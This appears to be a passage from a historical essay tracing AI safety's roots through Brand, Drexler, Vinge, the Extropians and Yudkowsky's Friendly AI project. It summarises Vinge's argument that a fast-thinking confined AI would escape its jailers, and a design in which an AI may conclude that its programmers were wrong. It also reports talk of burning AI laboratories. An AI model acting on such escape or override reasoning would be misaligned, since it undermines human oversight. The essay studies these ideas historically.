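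The disagreement affects what would count as AI safety inheriting these ideas. If the ideas spread through particular people, it should be possible to trace them from one person to the next. If they suit a certain kind of worker, they can reappear wherever such workers gather, and Barbrook told Schneider that this was happening around cryptocurrency and AI. AI safety researchers might then resemble the readers of *Wired* only because they have similar jobs.

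AI safety also differs from *Wired* in its forecast. The magazine's writers expected the new technology to set people free, while AI safety researchers fear that AI may kill everyone. If this tradition influenced the field, it more likely shaped the field's choice of remedy than its forecast.

### Brand, Drexler and Vinge

Brand recalled in his foreword to *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a book about nanotechnology, that he had followed the work of the engineer Eric Drexler since 1975, when Drexler was a student designing space settlements. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, and warned of the hazards. That year he and Chris Peterson set up the Foresight Institute to secure the benefits of such technologies while avoiding accidents and misuse. Brand joined its board of advisers and urged the couple to hold the first conference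 on nanotechnology, which took place at Stanford in 1989.

Foresight's purpose was close to the one AI safety later adopted. Its founders expected a technology that did not yet exist to transform the world, and they tried to prepare for what might go wrong. But they did not dismiss politics. In a preface to the same book, Drexler wrote that decisions about such technology were too important to leave to "a handful of specialized researchers" or to a hasty political process. He hoped that wider understanding and longer deliberation would produce better political decisions. Brand sounds more like the communes in his foreword, where he places the ultimate responsibility on "every person aware of it" and does not mention governments.

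Brand's circle had no agreed position on the matter either. *Nanotechnology Critique*, published in the *Whole Earth Review* in 1990, compared Drexler's self-copying robots with the more modest things that a chemist and a chip engineer meant by "nanotechnology", and concluded that everybody and nobody was right.

Brand had read about the Singularity in one of Vinge's novels, and the idea had "haunted" him. When he guest-edited an issue of the *Whole Earth Review* in 1993, he invited Vinge to write about it. The magazine, which had grown out of the *Catalog*, thus printed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and a dispute about how to control the result.

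Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge (1993) disagreed in *Technological Singularity*, and asked readers to imagine being prisoners who think a million times faster than their jailers. A prisoner who needed ten years to plan an escape would escape after about five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge also doubted that designers could build rules into the machine, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

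Vinge was equally doubtful about governments. Even if all of them were in "deadly fear" of the Singularity, he argued, progress towards it would continue, because a country that banned an advance would hand it to a rival. The New Communalists thought politics had failed morally and in practice, whereas Vinge thought competition would defeat even well-meaning politicians. A researcher could reach his conclusion by studying any arms race, without any influence from Stewart Brand.

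Vinge still believed that people could influence how the change began. He favoured work that made people more capable, and suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. These ideas apply Engelbart's programme to a new danger, and come closer than anything else in the essay to the faith in tools expressed in the *Catalog*.

The contact between Brand's circle and these two writers is therefore well documented, but its effect is harder to judge. Vinge had already presented his paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, so Brand gave the idea a larger audience but did not originate it. The idea then most likely reached AI safety's founders through transhumanists such as the Extropians, who had their own reasons for distrusting the state.

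### A borrowed title

Another apparent link is much weaker. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do. Its title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, in which people and computers live in harmony and machines free people from work so that they can return to nature. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan meant the poem seriously.

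The Diggers, a group of activists and street performers in San Francisco, first published the poem through their press. According to the University of Delaware Library's *Richard Brautigan and The Diggers*, the press also issued a poetic curse on the men in the Pentagon that year, and a notice for a reading in support of a peace mobilisation. The poem therefore did not come entirely from the side of the counterculture that had given up on protest.

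Amodei's text is better evidence of what he thinks than his title, which shows that he liked a phrase, but the evidence in the text is mixed. He dislikes that many AI leaders talk about the future as if they were prophets leading people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. He also objects to a "sci-fi" tone that brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. Peace and governance make up one of his five main subjects. In January 2026 he followed the essay with a 20,000-word one on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

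Other passages come closer to the framing that critics have in mind. Amodei lists laws and slow-changing habits among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with the speed of experiments and the shortage of data. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, for instance by helping to create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for medical trials. He treats laws here mainly as a source of delay, although he insists on staying within ethical bounds. But many people with no ties to the counterculture also think medical trials take too long, so the similarity is too general to prove that his view came from it.

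### A small group with better technology

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), whose title uses slang for ordinary people, criticizes AI safety for growing up on the belief that a small group of very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could save the world without asking anyone's permission. In this framing, the danger comes from a technology, the people who understand it best must act, and a solution is a better technology. Politics, in this view, mostly distracts the experts or makes the danger worse.

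| | Danger | Who must act | Remedy | Place of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Communalists | War and bureaucracy | Small communities | Tools and a new state of mind | Something to leave behind |
| Californian Ideology | Interference with invention | Engineers and entrepreneurs | Markets built on new technology | It should keep out |
| AI safety, as Transformer describes its early habits | A machine that nobody can control | A small group of experts | Technical research and private persuasion | A few officials to brief quietly |

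The last cell of the table matters because "avoided politics" is too strong a description of the field. Transformer reports that the field's discussions took place among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, which is a kind of politics, though one without voters. Unlike the New Communalists, who wanted nothing to do with Congress, AI safety advocates wanted to influence the right people there.

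This framing makes it hard to see how the experts look from outside. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell the field's stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power when both lead to the same results. It also hides the possibility that the experts trying to prevent the danger will add to it. Bostrom meant *Superintelligence* as a warning, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. If several groups each decide that the world is safest when they build the machine first, their shared concern leads them to race each other.

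The field's defenders can explain its early political quietness without the counterculture. For more than a decade after 2000, the field had few members and little public profile, and the machines they worried about did not exist. No party had a position on superintelligence, and no legislature was debating a bill that researchers could support. People in that situation will talk mostly to each other and work on what they can do themselves, with or without countercultural influence.

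Some also stayed silent because they feared that publicity would start the race they wanted to prevent, and OpenAI's founding suggests that this fear was reasonable. This explanation is in slight tension with the first, that nobody would have listened, but they can both be true if voters would have ignored the publicity while investors acted on it.

Foresight's history is evidence against explaining the habit by the field's small size alone. Nanotechnology was also speculative and little known in 1991, yet Drexler and his co-authors wrote a popular book so that more people could take part in decisions about it. A book is much less than a campaign, but it shows that a small field with no political audience can try to build an audience. The founders of AI safety therefore had some choice, and their fear of a race explains that choice at least as well as anything they might have inherited from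 Brand.

### Looking for allies

ChatGPT gave the field a mass audience in late 2022, and some researchers soon turned to the public. In 2023 Yudkowsky warned in *TIME* that a too-powerful AI built under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and the open letter calling for a pause appeared the same year. But the habit of keeping quiet persisted, which suggests that the lack of an audience had not been the only reason for it. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes. Their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular, and a couple of them faulted its preference for technical problems over public outreach.

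By 2026 the change had reached the field's oldest institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In February, Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders at its offices. In March, Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the AI race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. One of the movement's demands was that company heads commit to pausing if everyone else did.

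Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants a much broader coalition. He thinks that talk of extinction will never bring out large crowds, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He thinks these worries and the fear of superintelligence have the same cause, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. Leading the Future, a group of pro-AI campaign funds, has reported raising more than $75 million to support the industry's side. McCoy calls the AI safety field's reluctance to join in "anti-politics", and he expects Congress to act on AI with or without the field and to listen to whoever has organised voters.

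The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement of this kind. He argues that the measures that attract popular support, such as a ban on new data centres, may be poor policy, and that a coalition with many causes may drop extinction as one of them. He believes that the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

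Some evidence supports his worry about how such a movement might be run. The Center for AI Safety hired the former television producer John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him calling burning down the AI laboratories a "proper reaction". Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who had written about AI and extinction. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. It points out that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. This is only one comparison, and an imperfect one, because climate campaigners rarely say that everyone will die within a few years.

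McCoy and Leicht could both cite a poll by the research group Seismic, which found in 2025 that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The result supports McCoy because a cause that so few people put first will struggle to win alone, and it supports Leicht because coalition partners tend to bargain away whatever matters least to their members.

Both men are arguing about how to get laws passed, so neither dismisses politics. The old habit survives only as a doubt about whether people outside the field understand enough to help. Leicht described a huge gap in knowledge between the small group who think they are on the inside and everybody else, and said he had no solution.

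## The Extropians and libertarian optimism

The Extropians distrusted the state for economic reasons. Max More and his friends thought markets could do most of its work better, whereas Stewart Brand's readers turned away from government because they associated it with war and bureaucracy. The Extropian group was small, and journalists found it easy to mock. But several people who later defined AI safety's problems argued about intelligent machines on its mailing list in the 1990s, and much of what they wrote survives.

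### A creed and an archive

More, originally named Max O'Connor and from Bristol, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to write a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Tom Bell, who called himself Tom Morrow, and in 1988 they started the magazine *Extropy*. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They later founded the Extropy Institute, and the mailing list opened in 1991. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

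The committed membership was much smaller. In *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the list. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment. Members took hopeful new names, greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" and in some cases signed contracts to have their brains frozen after death. McClellan made fun of all this, but he also noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

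Max More listed the group's beliefs as a set of principles, which he kept revising. The early versions included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", the free-market idea that people can coordinate without anyone in charge. By the end of the 1990s he had replaced these with "perpetual progress" and "open society", and had added rational thinking. By 2003 he was writing that the principles "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies". They had moved away from a particular economic theory towards a general liking for freedom and experiment. The institute's board closed it in 2006, calling its mission "essentially completed", but the mailing list continued.

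*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an original archive of about 130,000 messages from 2,000 people over roughly eight years. For a long time the archive was hard to search because the site hosting it had told search engines to ignore the messages, according to a comment on lukeprog's timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The comment also announces a copy on the website of Wei Dai, a cryptographer.

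| Person | Evidence of involvement | Later connection with AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wrote in 1996 that he subscribed, and was still posting in 1999 | Co-founded the Singularity Institute |
| Nick Bostrom | Debated Yudkowsky there in 1998 and 1999 | Founded the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Robin Hanson, an economist | Organised a debate there in 1998 | Promoted prediction markets and debated AI with Yudkowsky |
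| Eric Drexler | Received an invitation to Hanson's debate; others list him as a member | Joined Bostrom's institute and wrote about AI |
| Wei Dai | Others call him an original participant; he hosts the archive | Wrote for LessWrong on decision theory |

The evidence is strongest for the first three, who left signed and dated messages. Drexler was also connected to the group through the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded with Christine Peterson, who appears among the speakers in Extropy Institute's *Support our future*. Members also met in person. Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* (2025) quotes Hanson recalling Extropian parties at big houses in Palo Alto. He said the guests thought they could see where the future was going and would "eventually" be right, "but who knows exactly when".

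### Would a cleverer machine be a better one?

Yudkowsky was impatient with the group almost from the start. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a stranger whom *Fortune* had interviewed, mentioning that he subscribed to the list and complaining that its members never did anything. That week he also proposed a pamphlet to introduce the public to the Singularity. Finney (1996), a programmer and later an early Bitcoin user, quoted the proposal in his reply. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to spread faster than "the Extropian culture" because it was a smaller idea and easier to grasp. He was already trying to separate the forecast about machines from the rest of the creed, two years before the list's best-known debate about the Singularity.

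Hanson organized that debate. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people who talked about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, among them I. J. Good and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

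Hanson saw the dispute as one about timing. In *Clarifying Timing Claims*, he observed that most people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson wanted an argument for that speed, and the closest thing he could find was on Yudkowsky's website.

Yudkowsky had given Good's intelligence explosion a timetable. He noted that computers designed by human engineers were doubling in speed about every two years, and supposed that computers as capable as people then took over the design work. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the speed would become infinite within four years.

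Hanson replied on 18 September that the past did not fit the model. If progress in computing depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have sped up in step with the tripling of the population after 1930, but it had not. If it depended on the number of people designing computers, doubling their number next year should halve the time to the next doubling of computing power, which nobody expected. Another member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce steady exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion.

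Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, answered the same day. He conceded that his calculation illustrated feedback and was not a realistic scenario, but he thought it was too cautious because it allowed for faster machines but not better ones. He was also confident because he thought he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability himself. With as much computing power as a human brain and the staff of a Manhattan Project, he expected to do it within five years, and he expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

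Hanson had the stronger case on the evidence available in 1998, because he based his objections on measurements while Yudkowsky replied largely with self-confidence. Hanson's own forecast was very different. In an abstract dated June 1998, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he argued from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about 150 years.

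Danger did not come up until December, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed whether a superintelligence would behave morally. Yudkowsky thought that if there was a right thing to do, a sufficiently intelligent being would work it out and do it. Bostrom was not at all sure. His objection, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and replied to, was that some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

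Yudkowsky and Bostrom drew opposite conclusions about design. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make the machine look for correct answers, without choosing the answers for it. Bostrom (1998) wanted them to build in a particular set of values. He thought the programmers would not need to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant a moral system to apply. Unlike Wiener's enchanted broom, which carries out its orders literally because it understands nothing else, Bostrom's machine would understand what its makers meant. The difficulty is making it care about their intentions.

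Brown (1998), another member, agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on a complex machine that rewrites itself. He drew the conclusion Yudkowsky had avoided, asking why anyone should build one, since doing so was "*extremely* dangerous".

The argument resumed in February 1999, when Yudkowsky suggested that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goals at all. He thought goals might be a quirk of human minds that a machine could do without. Bostrom (1999) answered in *Posthuman mind control* that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action. He separated goals from feelings with the example of a shrewd military commander who has no emotions about the war but must still know what he is trying to achieve.

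Bostrom also argued that nobody rationally chooses to change their most basic values. People's values may change at puberty, for instance, but not because they have weighed the alternatives. Yudkowsky replied that people do it whenever they change religion, and asked whether a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic isn't making a rational choice (Yudkowsky 1999). The disagreement matters for safety because a machine with bad values might grow out of them if basic values respond to reason. Otherwise, the first version has to be right, or people have to keep the power to correct it. Bostrom allowed that the values of machines of roughly human ability might shift if they were unclear, and concluded that people should be on guard against unexpected consequences.

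Much of AI safety's later theory is recognisable in these exchanges. In 2012 Bostrom published the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and by then Yudkowsky had come round to a similar view. The match is specific, and the contact is certain because both men took part in the exchanges. But nothing in the exchanges depends on libertarian economics, and a socialist could have given the example of the commander. For this part of the theory, the Extropians supplied a place to argue and an audience that took the ideas seriously, but not the premises.

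One of Bostrom's arguments did touch on the group's politics. Competition was the Extropians' favourite explanation of how good things arise without a planner, and Bostrom described how it could also end in human extinction. Another member thought that machines would end up with values people would share if they were as wise as the machines, and asked what more anyone could expect. Bostrom answered that selection pressures might instead favour selfish machines, indifferent to people, which would exterminate humanity and take its resources.

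### Prices in place of officials

The Extropians read the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used "spontaneous order" to mean patterns that nobody designs. Suppose frost kills part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price rises, a café in Oslo orders less, and a farmer in Vietnam plants more, though neither has heard about the frost. An official arranging the same response would need to know how much coffee every café could do without and how much every farmer could grow. Millions of people each hold a little of that knowledge, and much of it goes out of date before anyone can collect it. More told McClellan that new research on self-organising systems supported this view, and gave a national medical plan as an example of what to avoid.

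Pollution is an obvious difficulty for the theory. A factory that dumps waste into a bay may save $100,000 a year and destroy fishing worth $300,000, and the price of its products won't reflect the damage because the factory doesn't pay for it. The usual remedy is a regulation that forbids the dumping. Max More proposed selling the oceans and the air instead. A company that owned the bay would charge the factory for the damage, and the factory would stop dumping because disposal would cost less. The owner would also have a financial reason to find out how much harm the waste did.

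Private ownership can work for a bay, but it is much harder to apply to air, which crosses borders and which everybody breathes. Somebody would have to decide who first owned the air, trace each pollutant to a chimney and make the polluter pay. Courts and police would do at least part of that work, so More's plan would still need a state, which would enforce property rights instead of setting limits on pollution.

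The same reasoning has a worse problem when applied to advanced AI. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers releasing a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so even if the law makes it pay for all the damage, its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If the company would earn $50 billion from the release, it has a reason to go ahead. And if the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue. An economist who dislikes regulation therefore has a reason, within their own theory, to want rules that apply before the release.

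Some people who write about AI safety still share the Extropians' suspicion of government. Maxwell Tabarrok read through the Extropians' archive in 2023 and was surprised at how much of the modern debate about AI risk it already contained. He argues that campaigns for AI regulation can backfire, as he thinks happened with the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for, but in his view government has since used those powers for its own purposes. He also worries that making people afraid of AI builds support for bad policies as well as good ones.

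This is a reasonable warning about how to write a law. It is weaker as an argument against having one, because people can misuse property rights and damages suits too. The relevant comparison is between an imperfect rule and what companies would do without it.

### Betting on beliefs

Hanson applied the price system to knowledge. He called the method "idea futures", and people now call it a prediction market. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain machine exists by 2040 and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. Someone with good reason to think the chance is 50% will expect to make 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes up the price. Money and influence over the price shift from people who are merely loud to people who know something, without a committee having to decide who the experts are.

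He later extended the method to government. In the summer of 2000, members of the list were discussing his slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Under this scheme, elected representatives would choose a measure of how well the country was doing, and the government would adopt the policies that markets predicted would raise it. The scheme keeps a place for democracy, but it has the same weakness as Wiener's war game. If the official measure leaves something out, the markets will favor policies that sacrifice it.

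Prediction markets also work badly for the questions that matter most to AI safety. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 30 years is worth about 23 cents today, so even a contract that is certain to pay may sell for that little. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, avoided this second problem by paying the pessimist first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

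The bet is a small example of a habit that became common in AI safety. Researchers routinely give a probability of catastrophe or a date by which they expect some capability, and they think less of colleagues who won't. One clear route for the habit was the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote from 2006 and from which LessWrong grew. By the test of contact, the case for this influence is stronger than the case for libertarian politics or the communes' love of tools.

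Even without the Extropians, AI safety might well have picked up the habit of using probabilities from I. J. Good or from ordinary statistics. Statisticians, insurers and weather forecasters had put numbers on uncertain events long before the Extropians did. Good, a statistician, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. The idea that people should be willing to bet on their beliefs is more distinctively Extropian.

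The Extropians did not always live up to it either. In 1995 seven of them, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by 2026, so any earlier date was too optimistic. But when a reporter complained in 1998 that futurists rarely worry about when their predictions will come true, More replied that nobody could accurately time the breakthroughs on which longer life depended. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes his message. He may have been right, and refusing to guess can be more honest than giving a date, but it also means the forecaster can't be proved wrong.

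Even accurate forecasts of superintelligence have a drawback, because asking when it will arrive treats its arrival rather like an event no one controls. The date depends on what companies choose to build and what governments allow, and a forecast combines those choices into a single probability. Careful forecasters include the chance of a new law, but the question still encourages people to predict what companies will do before asking whether companies should be free to do it.

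### Firms, governments and the fear of AI

The Extropians saw danger more readily in governments than in companies. During the 1998 debate, Sullivan argued that the Singularity might in a sense already have happened, because companies were superhuman intelligences that could build a Boeing 747, which no single person could understand. He admitted that a company could act stupidly if its chief executive was stupid or had bad information. But he did not ask what happens when a company is clever and its interests conflict with everyone else's, which is the question AI safety researchers ask about machines.

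Critics of the field could reasonably call this a blind spot. If a company is already a powerful agent pursuing a simple goal, then rules about companies belong in any account of how to control such agents. The Extropians' creed made regulation an unusual remedy for them to propose, but they did discuss corporate power and who should be in charge. A thread from the summer of 2000 was titled "Corpocracy: End of Freedom & Private Ownership?", and Bostrom suggested in an early exchange that a superintelligence's moral code should let people overrule its other laws by democratic decision.

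People could also share the concern about AI without sharing the politics. In Amor Mundi's *Superlative Summary* (2007), from a blog hostile to much transhumanist thinking, a correspondent answers the blogger's complaint about the Extropians' libertarian legacy. The correspondent agrees that followers of the novelist Ayn Rand are common in transhumanist circles and finds them frustrating but, not sharing their ideology, sees no reason to answer for it. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the argument about AI merely because libertarians made it, but it doesn't settle whether libertarian assumptions influenced which remedies people considered first.

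The list members' later careers are better evidence on that point. Yudkowsky stopped trying to hasten the Singularity and began trying to make it safe. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate between him, More and other veterans. He still regarded advanced AI as a major threat to human survival, while other participants stressed the existential risk of *not* building it. They had shared a mailing list, a vocabulary and a hope of living for centuries, so their common background cannot by itself explain why they disagree.

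It hasn't fixed their views of government either. The 2023 open letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not quickly agree to pause. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that year went much further, calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs and for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. This is very far from privatising the air. Tabarrok's worry applies fully here, because an authority that can shut down any data centre in the world could use that power for other ends. People will accept that danger if they expect extinction without a ban, but may fear the authority more than AI if they think extinction is unlikely.

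## From hastening the singularity to making it safe

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky hoped to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but by 2023 he was calling for a worldwide ban on work that might produce it. For most of the years in between, he thought that careful people should learn to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. AI safety began with that plan, in which he assumed that nobody could stop advanced AI from arriving and that humanity had enough of a common will for one machine to serve everyone.

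### Starting an avalanche

Vinge already made the first assumption explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He doubted only whether it could happen. Single nerve cells might do far more computing than most people think, in which case the computers of 1992 fell short of a human brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware might stop improving before it caught up. Barring that, he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

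Vinge still thought people could influence how the Singularity began, and compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start. He had hoped that using computers to improve human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, but admitted he couldn't show this. One of his reviewers had pointed out that improving individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

If this argument is right, prohibition won't work and waiting lets somebody else start the singularity, so a responsible person should try to start it well. Vinge suggested some research projects to this end, and Yudkowsky started an organisation.

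### Full steam ahead

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia* describes his upbringing. At nine he read a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a long battle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthesia in childbirth. When somebody told him that a technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted easy applause or were secretly trying to regulate the technology out of existence.

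In 2008 he still thought this suspicion had a basis. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year from harmful medicines and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. On those figures, caution did between 4 and 24 times as much harm as good. But the comparison works only because both kinds of mistake are limited. It doesn't apply to a technology that could kill everyone, because nobody could withdraw it afterward, as regulators can with a harmful drug.

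His first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against, with unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been beating defence since 1945. While arguing, he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk, as well as individual lives.

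This gave him what he called "a different reason" for his existing plan to develop AI as fast as possible. He now wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

That remark is among the best evidence for inheritance in this history, because it comes from the person concerned and doesn't flatter him. He took his conclusion from an attitude he had absorbed as a child and found the argument afterwards. But he was writing ten years later and liked to draw lessons from his own mistakes, so he may have made the story neater than it was. Someone can also reach a correct conclusion for a poor reason.

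He took longer to give up the idea that intelligence would bring goodness, which he was still defending against Bostrom in 1998. He had reasoned that programmers didn't need to worry about a machine's values, because an intelligent enough machine would discover any moral truth that existed, and if none existed, nothing it did could be wrong. By his own account, he made this error at sixteen and could not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, his age when he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000.

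### Friendly AI and the case for hurrying

The institute still meant to build a superintelligence, but a benevolent one. In a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) offered a draft of the theory, which he was circulating "in the community first". The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out that June. It used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them.

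Since such a system might improve itself far beyond human ability, Yudkowsky ruled out any design that relied on keeping it stupid or misinformed. He also assumed that people could not restrain it by force. Wiener's argument had left two remedies: giving the machine the right purpose and keeping the power to intervene. Yudkowsky largely gave up on intervention, writing that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost".

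He tried to recover some of the lost safety in the design of the AI itself. His system would treat its programmers' instructions as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself, so it could conclude that the programmers had expressed themselves badly or were wrong.

Yudkowsky argued for hurrying because building an AI takes less skill as computers become more powerful. People can let the computer try out huge numbers of designs. But making the AI Friendly takes understanding, which extra computing power doesn't provide. Suppose that building an AI takes 100 units of skill today and ten fewer each year, while making it safe always takes 60. For the first four years, anybody skilled enough to build one is skilled enough to make it safe. After that, some people can build an AI but can't make it safe, and eventually somebody may create one by accident.

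The argument depends on the 60 staying fixed. If researchers used the extra years to find a simpler theory of safety and teach it widely, the number would fall, and delay could help. Yudkowsky hoped to spread his theory this way, but he expected computing power to keep growing whatever anyone did, so he saw no advantage in starting later.

### Drexler's strategy

Drexler had taken a similar position on nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected local bans to move the research elsewhere, and thought a worldwide ban would be nearly impossible to verify because the work would look like ordinary chemistry and computing. He argued that the responsible course was for trustworthy people to develop the technology first and use their lead to build defences. These would include what he called "active shields", automatic systems that would find and destroy dangerous self-copying machines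 much as an immune system destroys bacteria.

Drexler's ideas match Yudkowsky's strategy in specific ways, and contact between the two is easy to document. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Drexler, who says the institute has begun to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. The similar ideas and documented contact make this one of the stronger cases of inheritance in AI safety.

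But the strategy became riskier when Yudkowsky applied it to AI. People building a shield against nanotechnology can hope to keep it separate from the weapon. With AI, the defence is itself a superintelligence, so its builders have to create the kind of thing they fear and make it safe. Yudkowsky accepted this risk because he thought the benefit was also greater. A Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology and every later danger, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

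### Bill Joy's "we"

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so the damage from one mistake or attack could spread without limit. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large installations, but Joy thought knowledge alone might be enough to use the new technologies. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

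In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky replied at length to Joy, who kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky objected that no such "we" existed. If humanity were united enough to forgo AI, he argued, it could more easily end hunger. He invited anyone who disagreed to start with a test case by ridding the planet of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He added that a ban obeyed only by law-abiding countries would leave AI to other countries, then to private groups, and finally to "a lone hacker in a basement".

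He also thought that people judge dangers badly when they face several. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding all risk of extinction and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. Another policy is certain to leave a 20% risk. The first sounds better to some people because it might remove the risk entirely, but its total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it can also support Joy. With these figures, a ban is the less risky policy if it has more than about a 78% chance of working. At 80%, the first policy's total risk would be 18%, slightly lower than the alternative's. The comparison therefore depends on how likely people are to cooperate, a question about politics and history that Yudkowsky answered with a few sentences about human disunity.

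His nuclear example is also less one-sided than he suggested. The world has not abolished nuclear weapons, but inspections and treaties have helped keep the number of countries that own them small. He could answer that even a few owners are too many when a single superintelligence would decide everything. That answer makes the case against Joy depend on a further forecast, that the first superintelligence will quickly become more powerful than everyone else.

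John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected the technologies forward without considering how society would shape them. Laws, markets and public opinion change what people do with an invention, so a forecast that omits them will exaggerate both its progress and its dangers. This argument counts against both Joy's alarm and the belief that the technologies' course is inevitable.

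The Singularity Institute later gave a milder version of its founder's answer. It argued that AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. This was a weaker claim than "impossible", but the institute drew the same conclusion, that it should concentrate on Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky rejected ordinary regulation too. He expected a committee to demand unbreakable rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, and he thought such rules would feel reassuring but fail. He also doubted that a court could tell a Friendly AI from one that merely had the right features on paper. Instead, he trusted that the cleverest researchers would run the most advanced projects and be the most likely to understand the danger. He shared some of the Extropians' confidence that competition would put the right people in charge. But a race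 rewards only skill at building AI, and skilled researchers aren't necessarily willing to slow down for safety.

### What Fred would want

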